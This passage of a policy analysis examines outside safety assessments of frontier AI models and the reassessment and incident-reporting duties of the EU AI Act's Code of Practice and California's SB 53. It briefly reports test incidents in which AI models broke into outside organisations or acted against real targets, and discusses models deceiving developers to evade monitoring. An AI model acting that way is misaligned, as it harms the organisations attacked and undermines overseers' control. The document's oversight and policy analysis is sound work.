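OpenAI's agreement with Transluce contains a more damaging restriction. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. Outsiders know least about these models, whose risks are the main reason to embed assessors. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, but this is a safeguard only if the committee acts on them.

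Assessors may also discover something that exposes the company to lawsuits. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach, and an AI developer could face a similar order. A company that volunteers for scrutiny could therefore end up worse off than one that refuses it. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear much of this risk but suggest ways to reduce it, such as letting the developer check the facts and publish a reply.

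They also mention contracts that would let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. This would undermine the arrangement, because a company could let assessors in and then withdraw whenever the results were bad. If companies won't take part without such a clause, the assessor should at least be free to announce that a company has used it.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but much less so for a finding that a safety claim was false. A fixed deadline would stop OpenAI from delaying publication indefinitely while it makes repairs.

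### Too few assessors, and their own security

Few organisations can do this work, and METR is assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its funding has improved, with commitments of around $71 million raised in six months. But if one group does most of the assessments, whatever it tends to overlook will affect all of them.

The investigation at OpenAI shows how much labour an outside assessment can take. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days on site and stayed for six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyse, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help, though the models' analysis was often unreliable. About 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and the assessors could not question the model involved. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a company employee who coordinates each assessment. These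 would save time on arrangements but would not increase the number of people able to judge whether a training method is safe.

Assessors can be a security risk. Attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents in one of them acted against real targets. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made, including live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, before resuming most of its work. These incidents strengthen the case for working on the company's own secured equipment and suggest that a small assessor should not hold copies of everything it examines.

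### The comparison with bank and nuclear inspectors

Some of the limits that critics dislike also exist in older industries. OpenAI's approval of Transluce's staff is not unusual in itself, since a country must consent to each international nuclear inspector sent there. Those inspectors can visit only agreed points within a facility, and the country's representatives can accompany them. Banks give European Central Bank inspectors a lockable office and read-only access to the relevant systems. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised.

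Bank examiners have a legal right to be there, but AISI has no power to make companies share their models, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. Even a government assessor therefore depends on companies' goodwill. In November, a committee of the House of Commons listed this missing power among the gaps in British law, along with the lack of independent checks of safety claims and of a power to stop dangerous development. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) also calls for attention to internal deployment and training, which few laws yet cover.

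A legal right of access would stop a company from shutting an assessor out, but it would not make the company act on the assessor's findings. If Transluce discovered a serious danger at OpenAI this month, it could tell executives and then the board's safety committee, but it could not order OpenAI to stop using the model. If the danger involved only an internal model, Transluce also could not publish the result.

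## Legal duties to reassess: California and the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to order a developer to reduce a model's risks or take it off the market. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, gives officials much weaker powers, but it also requires the largest developers to report on risk repeatedly. Under both laws, companies still do most of the assessing themselves.

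### Who has to comply

The AI Act places its strictest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models at or near the frontier that could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. SB 53 applies only above 10^26 operations, ten times as many, and reserves its main duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

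According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55 of the Act requires providers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The details are mainly in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute reproduces the chapter online. Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies may show that they comply with the Act in other ways, but signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty.

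Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but it must still comply with the Act.

The experts who led drafting of the chapter assumed that only five to 15 companies would have to follow it. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing limit within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the limit or take capability into account. California's revenue test avoids that problem, but it exempts small companies with dangerous models from most of the duties.

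### How the Code structures an assessment

A developer that follows the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. In doing so, it considers past incidents, near misses and forecasts, as well as how fast a harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it.

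The Code's list of four compulsory risks limits which risks a company can leave out. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's policy does not cover cyberattacks. But OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for all four compulsory risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI probably returned to this subject because of the European rules.

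For each risk, the developer writes scenarios, tests the model and works out how the harm could occur. Some tests must be open-ended, to reveal unexpected behaviour. The developer then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate", so the Code would not have prevented the confusion over what Anthropic meant by "low".

The developer must also define measurable risk tiers, based at least partly on capability, and the highest must be one the model has not yet reached. If a developer has only two tiers and its model reaches the second, as Astra did in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the developer needs to write a third. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

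The developer adds a safety margin when it compares a risk with its limits. The margin allows for later improvements in the model, tests that fail to bring out the model's full capabilities, and safeguards that are bypassed or disabled. The developer may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess the model, and it may have to restrict or recall it.

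The weakness is that the developer decides what is acceptable and how large the margin should be. But it has to justify both choices in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those required by national security law, so it gets more than METR's readers got from Anthropic.

### What reopens an assessment

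During development, signatories run lighter tests at points they have chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training or when more people gain access. They must complete a full assessment before release and repeat it whenever they have reasonable grounds to think their case for accepting the risk no longer holds.

Those grounds include new abilities or tools, new kinds of use, serious incidents, near misses and better testing methods. An incident involving a similar model can also count, so OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face might have obliged its competitors to reassess their own models. Each Model Report must also list the foreseeable conditions that would undermine its conclusion, which makes it harder for a company to dismiss them later.

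If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier case, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change to customers. This rule depends on the company recognising that the change matters. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to have only a small effect, so such a rule might not have led to a new assessment.

A fixed schedule covers some of what the triggers miss. A signatory must send an updated report on each of its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's abilities, behaviour and tools have not changed, or if the signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month. The signatory also reviews its whole risk framework at least once a year and checks whether it has followed it.

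### Monitoring and incident deadlines

Signatories can monitor their released models through user feedback, rewards for finding flaws, privacy-preserving logs and similar methods. They must also give independent evaluators free access to the strongest version of a model, to its written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not normally block publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. The Code sets for everyone some of the terms that Apollo and Transluce had to negotiate individually with OpenAI, but only for models already on the market.

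When a company's model contributes to a serious incident, directly or indirectly, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

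The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report has to explain the root cause.

The deadlines start on the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. Anthropic took about three months to notice the first of its test incidents, so the five-day deadline would have started only then. A company that searches its records carelessly can therefore report later. To limit this, the Code requires companies to keep track of relevant information before any incident occurs.

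### What the Commission has enforced

The Commission can ask for documents, evaluate a model itself, demand safeguards and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. A company with $30 billion in revenue could be fined up to $900 million. The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some hiring systems, but not these powers. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

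The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as the lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some of the most advanced developers were asked about protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. More than 30 companies also had to explain how they comply with copyright rules.

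Over the summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing Euronews, that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. By November it was asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

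Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission said in response that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests. But it does not extend to tests in real-world conditions, and the models did reach real systems. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

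If the lawyers are right, the Act has a large gap in its coverage of development, the stage at which the UK AI Security Institute now sees risks emerging. Signatories to the Code are expected to assess risk throughout development, but the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act's legal reach.

Staffing is a problem too. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chapter's lead drafters had called for the AI safety unit to have 100. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaigners and researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

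### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, making California the first US state with a law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety tests and a way to shut models down. He then asked a group of experts for advice. They took a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and SB 53 applies it by requiring companies to publish how they manage risk.

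As enacted, SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a framework describing its capability thresholds, safeguards, security and use of outside assessors. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any important change, with reasons, within 30 days. When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risk.

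SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

The most unusual duty requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The state does not have to release them, so outside researchers cannot rely on them to check a company's reasoning.

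Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $30 billion in revenue is 900 times as large.

A large developer also violates SB 53 if it fails to follow its own framework. This makes voluntary promises legally binding, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a promise to take "appropriate" measures is harder to break than a precise commitment to pause. The rule on publishing changes reduces this problem a little, because a company that weakens its framework must do so openly.

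### One update under both laws

Suppose a large developer has signed the EU's Code and sells one of its most capable models in both California and the EU. In 2027 it gives the model a browser and the ability to make payments. Employees start trying the new version on 1 February, and customers get it on 15 March. The company has chosen to send California its summaries at the end of each quarter.

| Date in 2027 | Event | EU Code | SB 53 |
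|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Internal use begins | Lighter tests at points set in advance | Next quarterly summary will cover this use |
| 12 March | Company approves its updated Model Report | Full assessment complete | – |
| 15 March | Update goes on sale | – | Public report due, if the update is a "substantial modification" |
| 19 March | – | Model Report due at the AI Office, five business days after approval | – |
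| 31 March | – | – | Summary of internal use due |
| 14 April | Company learns that thieves used the model to steal $10 million | Five-day deadline begins | No report required |
| 19 April | – | First incident report due | – |
| 17 May | Investigation continues | Progress report due | – |
| 31 May | Company resolves the incident | 60-day deadline begins | – |
| 30 June | – | – | Summary of internal use due |
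| 30 July | – | Final incident report due | – |
| 19 September | – | Next Model Report due | – |

In the EU, adding a browser and a payment tool to a model is enough to require a new assessment if the tools materially change what the model can do. In California, a company must explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. If it concludes that adding these tools is not a substantial modification, it does not have to publish a new report.

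California and the EU differ even more on the theft. In the EU, it counts as a serious cybersecurity breach if the AI Office regards $10 million as serious. It falls far short of California's $1 billion threshold. Even a billion-dollar theft might not qualify in California if the criminals closely directed the model, because California's definition covers only cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight.

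SB 53 does require a report if a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, as long as the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the company had discovered such deception on 14 April, its report would have been due by 29 April, or by 15 April if lives were in imminent danger.

California's officials learn more than the EU's about models used only inside a company. They receive a summary of the risks every quarter, while the EU's Code requires a Model Report only when a model goes on the market. This difference matters in cases like Astra's, where internal use began before the first warning.

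### The first year of SB 53

In November, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out such laws. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that several risks stopped being hypothetical in the year after SB 53 passed, and they expect incidents such as break-ins by models to become more frequent and more serious.

They call the law a critical first step, valuable mainly for the evidence it generates, which could help with the "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and too late. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar approaches. The choices California makes now could last for years, including which companies the law covers, how much detail their frameworks should include and how officials sort incident reports.

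Singer and colleagues also say that California still has to do three things: develop more people and organisations able to evaluate models, make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The invented theft supports the second point, because a law meant to produce evidence will produce little if most incidents fall below its threshold. Requiring confidential reports of smaller incidents and near misses would take companies some time, but officials could learn from them before a catastrophe.

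Since working on the guide, some of its contributors have moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the incident reports. Their range of experience is useful, but some now work for companies the law regulates.

Nobody can yet say whether SB 53 has made AI safer, and the state's yearly public incident summaries do not begin until 2027. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law each year. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compares the law with ten principles for governing AI, finds only partial or vague agreement with them, and questions whether disclosure is enough to deal with catastrophic risk.

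### Testing by governments

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) goes well beyond disclosure. It proposes mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, with less scrutiny for less advanced models. It also calls for stronger safeguards and limits as AI systems do more AI research on their own. Governments would already have the authority to demand more information or restrict access to computing power if a capability became too dangerous.

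Compulsory government testing would reduce the problem of companies designing the tests for their own models. Governments also hold secret information about weapons and cyberattacks that developers cannot use in their own tests. But government tests would miss the same things as other tests done just before release, and they would be slow or superficial unless governments first hired many more experts. If ten companies each released four major updates a year, an agency would have 40 assessments to complete annually. The EU's whole evaluation unit had 36 people in July.

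Governments could also define a single scale of hazard levels for all developers. The Code now lets each company write its own tiers, so one company's third tier may describe a less dangerous model than another's second. On a common scale, a model that can break into well-protected payment systems unaided would receive the same rating whoever built it. Regulators could then require the same safeguards from every company whose model is at a given level, and a company could not reduce its obligations by rewriting a definition.

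Keeping such a scale current would be difficult. The Code's lead drafters suggested reviewing their chapter about every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of task that models can complete would grow about 100-fold in that time. Levels tied to particular test scores would soon be useless, while levels that describe real harms, such as helping a novice shut down a power grid, would last longer. Someone would still have to judge whether a model had reached them.

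### The case for moving slowly

Singer and colleagues' concern about acting too early applies most to rules that require a particular test or safeguard, because that test or safeguard may be obsolete within a year. It applies much less to a duty to report incidents, which remains useful however the technology develops.

Cost is another concern. McGuireWoods considers SB 53's effect on innovation unclear, and expects businesses that merely use AI to face tougher security terms and shorter deadlines for reporting incidents. To limit the burden, the Code lets smaller companies write less detailed reports and lets developers reuse earlier assessments that still apply. A Model Report every six months is a modest expense for a company with billions in revenue, but a start-up that passed the computing limit might struggle to afford it.

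### Voluntary access in the United States

The United States has no general federal law of this kind. The White House issued an executive order on advanced AI at the start of June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that it came in the same week as a draft bill from members of both parties and a proposal from OpenAI for a federal framework. The order lets developers voluntarily give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly does not create a licensing requirement.

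If developers are really free to refuse, those that expect a bad result can do so, and officials will learn least about the most worrying models. If refusing could delay a launch, the scheme would work much like a licence, and developers would need to know in advance what could make a model unacceptable.
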